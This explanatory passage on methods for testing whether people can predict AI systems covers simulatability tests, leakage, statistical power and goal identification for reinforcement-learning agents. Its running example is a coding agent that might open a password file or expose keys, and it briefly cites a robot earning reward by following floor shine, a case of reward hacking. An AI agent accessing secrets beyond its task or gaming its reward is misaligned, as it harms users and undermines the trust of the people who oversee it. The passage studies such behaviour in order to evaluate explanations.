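Anderson and colleagues combined a written description with prediction for an agent that made a series of decisions. The agent controlled a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. At each step it had to attack one object, and it earned points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its friends took damage. The 124 participants were recruited at Oregon State University. None had majored in computer science or taken an AI course, but most had played strategy games. Each participant watched the agent make 14 decisions under one of four conditions, with about 30 people in each condition.

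One group saw reward bars. The agent had learned through reinforcement learning to estimate how many points each possible attack would bring in the long run, and it chose the attack with the highest estimate. The estimate was a sum of six parts, such as points for destroying enemy forts and penalties for damaging friendly ones:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the attack, and c runs over the six types of reward. The bars showed each part separately for each attack, 24 bars in all. Another group saw saliency maps, pictures in which brighter objects have more influence on the estimate. The software made these maps by changing one property of one object, such as by turning an enemy into a friend or changing its health by 30%, and measuring how much the estimate changed. A third group saw both kinds of explanation, and a fourth saw neither.

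After the last decision, participants described in writing the steps in the agent's method. Six researchers, two of whom had designed the agent, drew up a list that became 18 codes. Five of these made up the full score:

| What the description says about the agent | Points |
|---|---|
| It acts consistently | 25 |
| It tries to maximise its score | 25 |
| It attacks enemies rather than friends | 25 |
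| It prefers large targets to small ones | 12.5 |
| It prefers healthy targets to damaged ones | 12.5 |

The last two rows together form one of the four basic concepts that the researchers wanted people to grasp. Subtler correct observations earned 5 or 10 extra points, and errors lost between 2 and 15. For example, the answer "It always attacks the biggest enemy fort to get the most points, and it protects itself as much as it can" would earn 25 points each for consistency, for maximising the score and for attacking enemies, and 12.5 for size. It would lose 15 because the agent did not put its own survival first, leaving a total of 72.5. Two researchers coded a fifth of the answers with 90.2% agreement, and one then coded the rest. Changing the weights of the extra points and deductions made little difference to how the groups compared.

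Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with none (p = .005). This doesn't establish that both are better than one, because the researchers compared each group with the group that had no explanation. When they pooled the groups, participants who had seen reward bars scored higher than those who had not (p = .012), while the evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = .086). The group with both explanations also had access to more detailed maps than the group with maps alone, which may explain some of its advantage.

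People who had seen the reward bars reported more mental demand on a standard workload questionnaire than people who had seen only the maps, by about half a standard deviation. The group that saw both also reported more time pressure than the separate effects of bars and maps would predict when added together.

During training, the agent sometimes attacked at random and hit friends, and the learning method built the penalties for these accidents into the agent's estimates. The random attacks stopped after training, but the estimates still included heavy penalties for damage to friends, even for many attacks on enemies. The researchers nicknamed this flaw "paranoia". Only eight people described it, about one in eight of those who had seen the reward bars, where the penalties were visible. Nobody who hadn't seen the bars described it.

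Noticing the flaw earned 10 bonus points, so a person could score 100 without noticing it. This may be reasonable for testing whether lay users grasp the basics. A developer looking for faults would need to give the flaw more weight than the other items, because it is the only one that needs fixing.

### Good descriptions and poor predictions

Before each of the 14 decisions, participants also clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and wrote down why. They then saw what it did and, in three of the groups, an explanation. Their success at predicting varied widely from one decision to the next, and nobody's predictions improved noticeably over the session.

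The group that saw both kinds of explanation had written the best descriptions but made the worst predictions at decisions 6, 9 and 11. The group with no explanation did best at all three. At decision 6, one person without explanations correctly picked the enemy with the lowest health. A person who had seen both kinds considered the agent's own health, then which objects were enemies, and added that the agent "attacks enemies with more HP [health points]". This person's prediction was wrong, although the scoring list would have given credit for the statement used to make it.

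Anderson and colleagues attribute these failures to information overload. The group given the combination came last at three decisions, but this is weak evidence that the combination does harm, since each of the four groups would come last at three or four of the 14 decisions by chance. Reward bars helped at the three decisions where an enemy tank was on the map. The agent ignored such tanks unless there was no other enemy, and people who had seen the bars were more likely to expect this. Over the whole session, each group did best at some decisions, and the better descriptions brought no clear overall advantage in prediction.

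Among people who saw no explanation, those who had played strategy games for at least ten hours tended to write better descriptions (a correlation of 0.44), but their predictions were hardly any better (0.09). The description score may therefore have partly measured familiarity with such games and the vocabulary to talk about them.

When people describe an agent, they mostly state its tendencies, but predicting what it will do often requires knowing which tendency is stronger. The agent prefers large targets and healthy targets, but knowing this isn't enough to predict whether it will attack a large, damaged fort or a small, intact one. People may also predict well without being able to say why, much as Berry and Broadbent's operators ran a process they understood poorly. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one method, and the web company should have its programmers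 both describe the agent and predict what it will do.

People's reasons for their predictions help connect the two measures. Anderson and colleagues also coded these reasons and found that people with reward bars alone often guessed what the next set of bars would look like and predicted the action from that. They did this at an average of 3.5 of the 14 decisions, compared with 1.0 for people with saliency maps alone. They also referred to the current state of the game less often than any other group. The bars seem to have drawn their attention away from the board, which would not have been clear from the final descriptions or the number of correct clicks. If a programmer expects the agent to leave the password file alone, one written sentence explaining why may be enough to show whether the guide needs more detail on .gitignore or on permissions.

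## Testing whether users can predict the system

Two main tests measure how well the web company's programmers can predict its coding agent. In forward simulation, people predict the system's output on a new input. For example, a programmer reads a task that she has never seen the agent attempt and predicts whether the agent will open the password file. In counterfactual simulation, people see an input and the resulting output, then predict how the output would change if a known part of the input were different. For example, the programmer learns that the agent opened the password file while repairing a login page, and predicts whether it would still have done so if .gitignore had listed that file.

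A single accuracy score reveals little about an explanation, because people can predict much of a system's behaviour from common sense. Testers therefore measure accuracy with and without the explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020) developed versions of both tests in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, and later studies have built on them.

### The two procedures step by step

Their forward test has four phases:

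1. People study 16 inputs together with the correct answers and the system's outputs, but without explanations.
2. They put these examples away and predict the system's output on 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They return to the same 16 examples, which now come with explanations.
4. They put the examples away again and make a second prediction for each input from phase 2.

The counterfactual test needs only two phases:

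1. People see an input, the correct answer, the system's output and an altered version of the input. They predict the output on the altered version.
2. They see the same material again with an explanation of the original output, and predict again.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) puts the counterfactual test into symbols. If x is the original input, y the system's output, x′ the altered input, e the explanation and P the predictor, then:

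first prediction = P(x, y, x′)

second prediction = P(x, y, e, x′)

Only e differs between the two lines, so e should account for any change in accuracy. This inference is safe when P is a computer program that starts afresh each time. But a person answering a question for the second time has had practice and more time to think, and in the forward test has also studied the examples twice. Hase and Bansal attribute all improvement to the explanations, but they could have measured how much people improve without explanations by having another group complete both rounds without them. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, avoided the problem by comparing separate groups, one of which never saw explanations.

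Participants also need a clear instruction to predict the system's answer, even when they think it is wrong. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, told people to guess what a "robot" would say and leave out their own opinion. Without this instruction, someone who knows the subject can ignore the system, answer every question correctly, and score 80% on a system that is right 80% of the time. Some people will do this despite the instruction, so Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of items that the system got right and wrong, which meant that always giving the correct answer scored only 50%. In the counterfactual test, the output changed for half the altered inputs, so always predicting no change also scored 50%.

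Balancing also helps when the behaviour is rare. In the specification for the coding agent, Ana and Ben predicted whether the agent would expose a key with 80% and 78% accuracy on ordinary tasks, of which only 5 in 100 exposed one. In a test with equal numbers of exposing and safe tasks, Ana would score 80% and Ben 60%, because he foresees only two in five exposures. The balanced score shows the difference between them but not how accurate they will be at work, so the company should also report accuracy separately for exposing and safe tasks.

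Hase and Bansal required a prediction on every item. If people may skip items, an explanation that lets them predict only 10 items out of 100 correctly can score 100%, because they can skip the other 90. Hong and Roth also required a guess, but let people rate their confidence and note when they had guessed at random. Block and Ragan recommend combining predictions with confidence ratings and written reasons.

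### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

In an early proposal for forward simulation, people received an input with its explanation and predicted the system's output for that same input. Many explanations make this trivial. The popular method LIME, for example, displays the probability that the system assigned to its answer, so people can read off the answer and score well without understanding the system. An explanation that stated only the answer would produce the highest scores. To avoid this problem, Hase and Bansal tested people on different inputs from the ones that were explained.

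Sometimes a tester has only explanations of the tested inputs. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, propose a correction for such cases. They first check whether a predictor can work out the system's output from the explanation alone, without the input. If so, the explanation "leaks". They then calculate the gain in accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and take the plain average:

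adjusted gain = ½ × (gain on leaking items + gain on non-leaking items)

Suppose 80 explanations out of 100 leak. Accuracy rises by 25 percentage points on those items and by 5 on the other 20. The ordinary gain is 21 points (0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 5), while the adjusted gain is 15 ((25 + 5) / 2).

Hase and colleagues do not consider leaking the answer a defect in itself, because people's own explanations usually do it. They estimate that about 85% of human-written explanations leaked in one collection and 97% in another. At 97%, the remaining 3% of items determine half the adjusted score, which makes it very unstable. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) also questions whether averaging the leaking and non-leaking groups solves the problem when trivial explanations give away the answer. Testing on different inputs is simpler where possible.

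Using different inputs doesn't entirely remove the risk. If the guide to the coding agent includes a sentence saying that listing a file in .gitignore makes no difference, the question about .gitignore tests only whether people read that sentence.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found a less obvious leak in tests that used language models as the readers. The researchers replaced meaningful categories such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", so that the models could not simply classify the text themselves. A dummy explanation that only revealed which category each label stood for beat every real explanation method they tried. A dummy of this kind is easy to add to a human study, and a real explanation that cannot beat it has not been shown to be useful.

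### Calculating the gain

Simulatability gain is the accuracy of people's predictions with the explanation minus their accuracy without it:

gain = accuracy with − accuracy without

When people already predict well, little room for improvement remains. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

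Suppose the programmers correctly predict 70 of the agent's 100 decisions without the guide and 79 with it. The gain is 0.79 − 0.70 = 0.09, and the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, which means the guide removed 9 of the 30 errors. A normalised gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, 0 would mean no benefit, and a negative value would mean that the guide misled people more often than it helped them.

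Normalised gain becomes unreliable when people's accuracy without the guide is already close to perfect. If that accuracy is 0.95, two more correct answers in a hundred give a normalised gain of 0.40, and two fewer give −0.40. Mayne and colleagues warn about this, and an evaluator can guard against it by reporting accuracy with and without the guide alongside the gain.

The formula also assumes that perfect prediction is possible. But a coding agent may behave differently when it attempts the same task twice. If it opens the password file in eight out of ten runs, even someone who understands it perfectly can predict a single run correctly only 80% of the time. If every item were like this, the rise from 0.70 to 0.79 would remove nine tenths of the avoidable errors, although the normalised gain would still be 0.30. Running each task several times before the study shows the highest score anyone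 could reach.

### Five kinds of explanation compared

Hase and Bansal applied their procedure to two systems. One judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. The other used a table of personal details, such as those in a census, to judge whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. They tested five kinds of explanation:

- LIME listed the five words or facts with the most influence on the output near that input, with a weight for each.
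- Anchor gave a rule, such as a word whose presence made it very likely that the output would stay the same.
- The prototype method showed the most similar example from a stored set, and what made it similar.
- The decision-boundary method changed the input step by step until the output flipped.
- The composite combined all four.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, so there were 39 sessions, with 2,166 predictions in total. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people received explanations. The "film reviews" and "income" columns combine both tests, and the last two columns group the same predictions by test.

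| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two figures in bold are statistically significant (p = .014 and p = .032). With 20 comparisons, about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation helped, and neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. Users given prototype explanations also predicted a slightly different system from everyone else, because the prototype method uses its own model.

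However, the study could easily have missed real benefits. Each combination of explanation and data had only about four sessions, and the margins of error were 8 to 13 points either way. LIME's result for film reviews, for example, is compatible with a gain of 10 points. The study therefore can't show whether most of these explanations help a little or not at all.

Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. These ratings didn't reflect how much the explanations improved prediction. For the income system, people gave the composite an average of 5.1, the second-highest rating, though it improved their accuracy by only 0.3 points. Hase and Bansal then checked whether people who rated an explanation more highly were more likely to predict the altered case correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with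 a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Ratings may be weakly related to accuracy, but they would be a poor substitute for testing whether people can predict the system.

Some participants said they had trouble remembering the explained examples during the forward test. Arora and colleagues tried to fix this by giving one test item after every two explained ones. Their participants predicted whether a system would call a hotel review genuine or fake, a task on which people have few reliable intuitions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, at 53.1% without explanations and 54.5% for people who had seen how much weight a simple system gave to each word, so memory was evidently not the only obstacle.

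The same people also tried to edit reviews to lower the system's confidence in its answer, and here the word weights did help. On test items, where the weights were no longer visible, people who had seen them lowered the system's confidence by an average of 8.9 points, compared with 5.9 for the others. Those who had seen the weights had apparently learned that certain words mattered, but not how the system combines all the words in a review to reach its answer. A prediction test scored only as right or wrong can miss such partial knowledge.

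### A large rise in confidence and a small rise in accuracy

Hong and Roth gave the counterfactual test to 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. The language model GPT-4 had answered yes-or-no questions and explained its answers. The researchers altered 50 of these questions in seven ways each. In the first phase, participants saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and an altered question. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation.

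Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5, while accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.634. That is a normalised gain of about 0.05, or roughly 14 more correct answers out of 700. Language models that took the test in place of people gained far more.

| Altered question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background facts | 0.76 | 0.82 |
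| Replaces the key term with a related one | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Changes a condition in order to flip the answer | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Strengthens or weakens a word such as "all" | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Written freely by GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Written freely by Llama 3.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

Each row is based on 100 predictions per phase, so even the largest change, 6 points, is only about as big as its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation). The differences between rows are much larger. On questions with a changed condition, people did worse than chance, which suggests that many shared the same wrong expectation. One of these questions asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace bowling pins if someone first gave them the size, shape and weight of pins. GPT-4 had explained its original "no" by citing the awards' purpose as well as their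 shape and weight, so it was unclear whether the new condition would change the answer.

The participants' written reasons show that explanations helped some people find a principle they could apply to the new question. For example, one participant read that school lunch programmes serve eligible pupils and inferred that GPT-4 would answer that few students are guaranteed a lunch. Explanations misled other people into dropping a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail irrelevant to the new answer. For example, one participant read a comparison of mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and took it to mean that GPT-4 would answer that police work is dangerous.

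The instructions may have caused some of the errors. The written guidelines described the explanation as GPT-4's reasoning about the altered question, but the example on screen explained the answer to the original one. That explanation ended with the original answer, so anyone who took the guidelines literally might have copied that answer.

### How many predictions a small gain requires

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations improved people's predictions, but a gain of two points could easily be chance. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and all n predictions in each phase are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

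SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, a gain of 0.02. With about 700 predictions per phase, the standard error of the gain is 0.026. The 95% confidence interval, which is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from about −0.03 to +0.07. The explanations may therefore have raised accuracy by as much as seven percentage points or lowered it by as much as three.

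Before a study, the same quantities show how many predictions it needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% level, the number per condition is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Detecting a rise from 0.614 to 0.634 requires about 9,200 predictions per condition, while detecting the web company's rise from 0.70 to 0.79 requires about 360. Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number required, so the company should first decide how small a gain would still justify the guide. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) describes this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, as the gold standard for justifying a sample size in quantitative studies.

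These figures change when the same people answer the same items in both phases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for such paired results, where r is the correlation between the scores in the two phases:

SE(paired) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two accuracies. If r is 0.5, the standard error in Hong and Roth's study falls from 0.026 to about 0.018, and the number of prediction pairs needed falls to about 4,600. If people mostly repeat their first answer, the correlation is higher and the standard error is smaller still.

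But repeated answers from one person give less information than answers from different people. If explanations help some people more than others, the result of a study with many answers from a few people depends heavily on who took part. The usual correction multiplies the squared standard error by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's gains on different items. If the 28 participants divided the 700 items equally, each answered 25. Even a correlation of 0.05 would then multiply the squared standard error by 2.2, which brings the standard error back up to about 0.027 and cancels the whole benefit of pairing.

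Asking several questions about the same starting item causes a similar problem. Miller calculated that, for one reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Hase and Bansal accounted for both kinds of grouping by repeatedly drawing random samples of their users and items and recalculating the gain each time.

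Adding people usually helps more than asking the same people for more answers. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about studies in which people rate the output of language systems. The most common design at one leading conference had three workers and 100 items. Given the typical variation in such ratings, that design could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the scale.

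### Choosing the altered inputs

In Hong and Roth's study, accuracy without explanations ranged from 0.36 to 0.82 depending on how the researchers had altered the question, but explanations changed it by two points on average. A tester can therefore make people look well or badly informed about the same system by choosing different questions. Mayne and colleagues describe three common mistakes in choosing them.

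A prediction test can change too little. Most earlier tests changed a single factor at a time, so they cannot show whether people understand how factors combine. For example, a coding agent might open the password file only if the task concerns logins and a software test has failed. A programmer who knows about each factor separately could pass a prediction test that changes one factor and still be surprised when both occur together. Very small changes can also make the test too easy. When an altered question was nearly a paraphrase of the original, many of Hong and Roth's participants predicted the same answer again and were right before they saw any explanation.

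Another mistake is to use irrelevant or incoherent alterations. Hase and Bansal's software replaced words in film reviews with words of similar meaning or use. It turned "rich with human events" into "vibrant with devoid events", and after seeing explanations, people made correct predictions about that sentence only 7 times out of 13. Anchor's rule for the original sentence depended on the word "bittersweet", which the software had also replaced, so the rule no longer applied. Hase and Bansal defend such items because the system has to respond to them somehow, which is a good reason to include strange inputs if the system will receive them in use. But a wrong prediction about a nonsensical sentence matters little to lay users of a film-review system.

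The third mistake is to test outside knowledge. Mayne and colleagues cite an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), which presented it as a good question when instructing language models to write test questions. In the example, a model answers that a bee hummingbird could not balance a scale with a pea on it, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1. The new question asks whether a pea could balance a scale with a dollar bill on it. The explanation shows that the model will compare weights, but not what weight it will use for a dollar bill. Someone who doesn't know that a bill weighs about a gram can understand the explanation perfectly and still get the prediction wrong.

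People also disagree about which predictions an explanation supports. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model compares the average lifespans of monkeys and humans, and the new question is whether turtles can outlive sharks. Some annotators thought the explanation was enough to predict the answer, while others objected that it contained nothing about turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues told annotators to follow the explanation where it was relevant and to fill gaps with their own knowledge. Annotators still agreed only moderately on factual questions, and less on a task about which of two replies was more helpful.

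Mayne and colleagues pair real cases from existing data that differ in at most two features, such as two patients with different ages and cholesterol levels, rather than altering cases themselves. The paired cases are therefore plausible and similar to each other. However, the test can only cover situations in the data, so it suits common behaviour better than rare behaviour.

Chen and colleagues argue that users and developers should decide which altered inputs matter to them. The web company could start from the decisions in its specification and vary details that differ between tasks, such as whether .gitignore lists the password file, whether the task mentions logins and whether a test has failed. It should finalize the list of variations before it sees any results. Hong and Roth suggest that sets of questions with larger gains are more informative, but a company that chose its questions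 on that basis would overstate how much the guide helps.

A single prediction about one file also doesn't test whether users understand how the agent's earlier actions affect its later ones. Testing this requires asking users to predict the agent's behaviour over many steps.

### A checklist of design faults

Most of these faults show up in the results, so an evaluator can look for them in a small pilot study, while there is still time to change the design.

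| Design fault | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| The explanation gives away the tested answer | People predict just as well from the explanation alone, or a dummy that merely states the answer does as well as the real explanation |
| People give the correct answer instead of the system's | Accuracy is high on items the system gets right and low on items it gets wrong |
| The tester counts practice as a benefit | A group that does both rounds without explanations improves about as much |
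| The items are too easy | Accuracy is close to 1 before the explanation, and the normalised gain swings widely after a few changed answers |
| The alterations rarely change the output | Always predicting "same as before" scores as well as the participants do |
| The items require outside knowledge | Written reasons for wrong predictions apply the explanation correctly but get an unrelated fact wrong |
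| People may skip items | Accuracy rises while the number of predictions falls |
| The test depends on memory | People do better on items that come soon after the explained examples, or when they can look back at them |
| The system's output varies from run to run | Repeated runs on one input disagree, and even the system's developers cannot predict them all |
| The study has too few people or starting items | The confidence interval includes both zero and a worthwhile gain, or the result depends on one person or item |

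## Testing understanding of agents that act over many steps

Suppose a coding agent takes 200 steps to repair a login page. Of these, 190 are routine, such as opening a file, changing a line or running the tests, and ten matter, such as opening the password file or deleting a folder. A programmer who predicts only those ten steps incorrectly is still right 95% of the time.

Asking people to predict every step of a run can underestimate how well they understand the agent. If someone predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, they will get 20 steps in a row right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and 200 in a row almost never. They may still know how the run will end, just as a passenger who can't predict a taxi's every turn may know it is going to the station.

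An evaluator therefore also needs to ask about longer stretches of behaviour and about the agent's goals. Most research on such questions concerns agents trained by reinforcement learning. Training rewards these agents for their total score over an episode, which is one full run of the task, so a single action often makes sense only in light of what comes later.

### Four things to predict

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) compare four kinds of prediction and illustrate them with a small grid world. Farmers grow crops, skeletons attack everyone, and soldiers defend the farmers. The agent controls one soldier.

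| What people predict | Correct answer in the example | What the tester needs | How people can guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | The soldier moves north | Recorded situations and a manageable list of actions | Pick the most common action |
| Sub-goal (aim for the next few actions) | Cross the nearest bridge | Someone to label the agent's aim in each situation | Pick what a sensible player would do next |
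| Goal | Protect the villager, rather than only kill skeletons or die quickly | Several reward functions, and an agent trained on each | Pick the goal that sounds most reasonable |
| Change that would alter the action | Move the villager three squares closer, so that the soldier has time to attack the nearest skeleton | A way to rerun the agent in the changed situation | Pick the most drastic change |

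Each question is also unsuitable for testing explanations that contain its answer, such as a sentence stating the next action. Sub-goal questions work with the widest range of explanations, but their correct answers are the hardest to establish. Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers may have to label situations by hand. A participant who disagrees with a label may understand the agent better than the researcher who assigned it.

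For the last row, proving that a change is the smallest one that would alter the action can take a lot of computing, since the tester has to rule out every smaller change. The tester can avoid this by offering a short list of changes and running the agent on each one.

As in other prediction tests, a comparison group shows how much people can predict from common sense. Gyevnar and Towers recommend giving this group no explanation, or only a plain description of the agent's next action.

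### Identifying an agent's goal in Ms. Pacman

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, put the goal question to 100 people. They used Ms. Pacman, an arcade game in which the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. After the player eats an energy pill, the ghosts turn blue for a short time and the player can eat them too. The researchers trained four agents, each with a different reward:

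- Eat dots: +1 for each dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts: +1 for each pill and each blue ghost.
- Survive: +0.5 for each time step alive.
- Lose a life: −0.5 for each time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

Participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and chose which of the four goals that agent was pursuing. Each participant answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind. They also rated from 1 to 5 how well each kind helped them understand the agent's goal.

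| Explanation | Correct answers | People with at least 3 of 4 right | Average rating for understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 44 | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 9 | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the agent's next action | 28.7% | 8 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map of what most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 5 | 3.23 |
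| Random guessing | 25% | about 5 | |

The two explanations that covered the agent's future did best. The other two covered only its next action, and their results were within about two standard errors of guessing. This isn't surprising, since all four agents might turn left at the same junction for different reasons.

With the video, people correctly identified the agent that ate energy pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but they mistook the dot-eating agent for it slightly more often (46 answers) than they recognised the dot-eating agent correctly (41). An agent that crosses the maze for pills also eats many dots on the way, so a short clip may not be enough to tell the two apart. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four agents. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people considered important for a given goal differed from those that mattered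 to the agent's neural network. If so, the maps consistently misled people, which is worse than giving them no information.

The agent trained to lose lives tested whether people can recognise a goal that no human player would have. With the video, 45% of answers were correct, while 28% named energy pills and ghosts and 21% named survival. With the reward forecast, 50.5% were correct, compared with an average of about 30% for the other three goals. But this was the only agent that expected negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus sign alone. Adding a second goal with negative rewards would test whether they had understood anything more.

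A preference for certain answers can also look like understanding. With the next-action sentence, people correctly identified the surviving agent 46.5% of the time. But they chose "survive" for 144 of all 400 answers, and random answers with the same share of "survive" would be right about this agent 36% of the time. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe that agents want to survive or eat dots rather than die. That can't fully account for the answers, because people chose "lose a life" 86 times and the sensible "eat energy pills and ghosts" only 59 times.

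People's own ratings poorly predicted their accuracy. They rated the next-action sentence almost as highly as the video, although they were 24 percentage points less accurate with the sentence, and they gave the second most accurate explanation the lowest rating. With the next-action sentence, only 20.8% of "very confident" answers were right. Confidence was somewhat more informative with the video, where accuracy rose from 31.2% for "unconfident" answers to 60.3% for "very confident" ones.

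Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, that four questions per explanation were few, and that there was no attention check halfway through. The study also had no group without explanations, although the next-action sentence comes close to the baseline that Gyevnar and Towers recommend. More importantly, no participants saw an ordinary clip of the agent playing. The video may have worked because it showed the agent in action, in which case the method for choosing a similar situation contributed little.

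The answer key may also be wrong. It lists the reward that the researchers used in training, but the linen robot shows that an agent can earn its reward by following something else, such as the shine on a floor. The Ms. Pacman agents also sometimes pursued their assigned goals badly, so a participant who sees an agent run into a ghost and answers "lose a life" may be describing its behaviour accurately. Before using such a test, an evaluator should watch enough full games to confirm that the agents behave differently.

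### Choosing which moments to show

Showing people more of an agent's behaviour is an obvious remedy, but nobody can watch thousands of games. A policy summary is a short selection of moments, usually video clips, that is meant to convey how an agent behaves in general. A widely used method called HIGHLIGHTS selects moments in which the choice of action makes a large difference. It uses the agent's estimates of long-run reward, Q(s, a), as did the reward bars in the study by Anderson and colleagues. A simple measure of a situation's importance is the gap between the best and worst estimates:

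importance(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

In an empty corridor, the linen robot might expect 40 points if it drives on and 38 if it pauses first, so the importance is 2. At the top of a staircase, it might expect 40 points if it turns and −60 if it drives on, so the importance is 100 and the summary should include the staircase. Choosing moments by importance alone might produce five clips of the same staircase, so a version called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV adds a moment only if it differs enough from those already chosen.

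In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2022) tested these summaries with 133 people and three Pacman agents. One agent had learned from the normal score, one earned rewards only for power pills (also called energy pills), and one received an extra penalty of 100 when a ghost ate it. Each summary showed five moments, with the ten steps before and after each. Some participants saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and others saw moments drawn at random from the agent's games. Half of each group also saw saliency maps laid over the video.

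Participants selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy and described the strategy in writing. They then saw summaries of two agents at a time and chose which agent they would want to play on their behalf. People who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries were significantly better at selecting the important objects than those who saw random moments. Among participants without saliency maps, those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries also chose the better agent more often than those who saw random moments.

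The saliency maps made no significant difference, though there were trends suggesting that they helped people write better descriptions when the clips were well chosen and choose between agents when the clips were random. Most participants didn't mention the maps when they justified their answers, and one wondered whether an agent that "looked" around the board was better than one that focused on a small area. Huber and colleagues conclude that the choice of moments mattered more than the maps. Anyone testing explanations of single actions also chooses which actions to explain, and that choice alone may change how much people learn. The follow-up study, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), replaced the maps with reward bars.

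Summaries of this kind can also hide what an evaluator most needs to see. *I Don't Think So* (2021) notes that two agents with very different abilities can look alike if they act similarly in their most important moments, and proposes showing moments where the agents disagree. The importance score also depends on the agent's own estimates. If the linen robot wrongly expects no penalty for a wet floor, the gap there will be small and the summary will probably leave the wet floor out.

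Clips also leave people to work out the general pattern for themselves. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had a language model write the summary instead. Their software turned 50 episodes into text, from which the model described the agent's habits and weaknesses. People preferred these summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos and did as well or better at identifying which agent a summary described. The method could suit coding agents, whose activity is already mostly text, but the language model may describe habits that the agent doesn't have. For agents that work in teams, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports that a new kind of summary helped 20 people answer questions about how the agents coordinated, though their ratings showed little preference for it.

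### Explanation as the smallest useful correction

All these methods give every reader the same explanation. Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University instead bases each explanation on what a particular person gets wrong. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, call this approach model reconciliation. It applies to agents that plan by using an explicit description of the world to find the optimal sequence of actions for reaching a goal.

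Let R be the agent's own model, which lists the facts, the available actions, and what each action requires, changes and costs. Let H be the human's idea of that model, and let π be the agent's plan. The plan looks strange to the person when H contains a cheaper one. An explanation E is a set of corrections to H, all of them true according to R, after which the person can find nothing better than π:

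cost of π in (H + E) = lowest cost of any plan in (H + E)

The software searches for the smallest E that satisfies this condition. It starts from H and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on, checking each time whether π has become the best plan.

Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a real one-armed robot that has to carry a block to another room. The human doesn't know that Fetch can topple if it drives with its arm stretched out, that it must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or that its "tuck" action does both.

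| What the person believes | Cheapest plan in that person's mind | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can always move | Pick up, move, put down | 3 |
| It must tuck its arm before moving | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | 4 |
| It must also lower its torso, and tucking doesn't do that | Pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | 5 |

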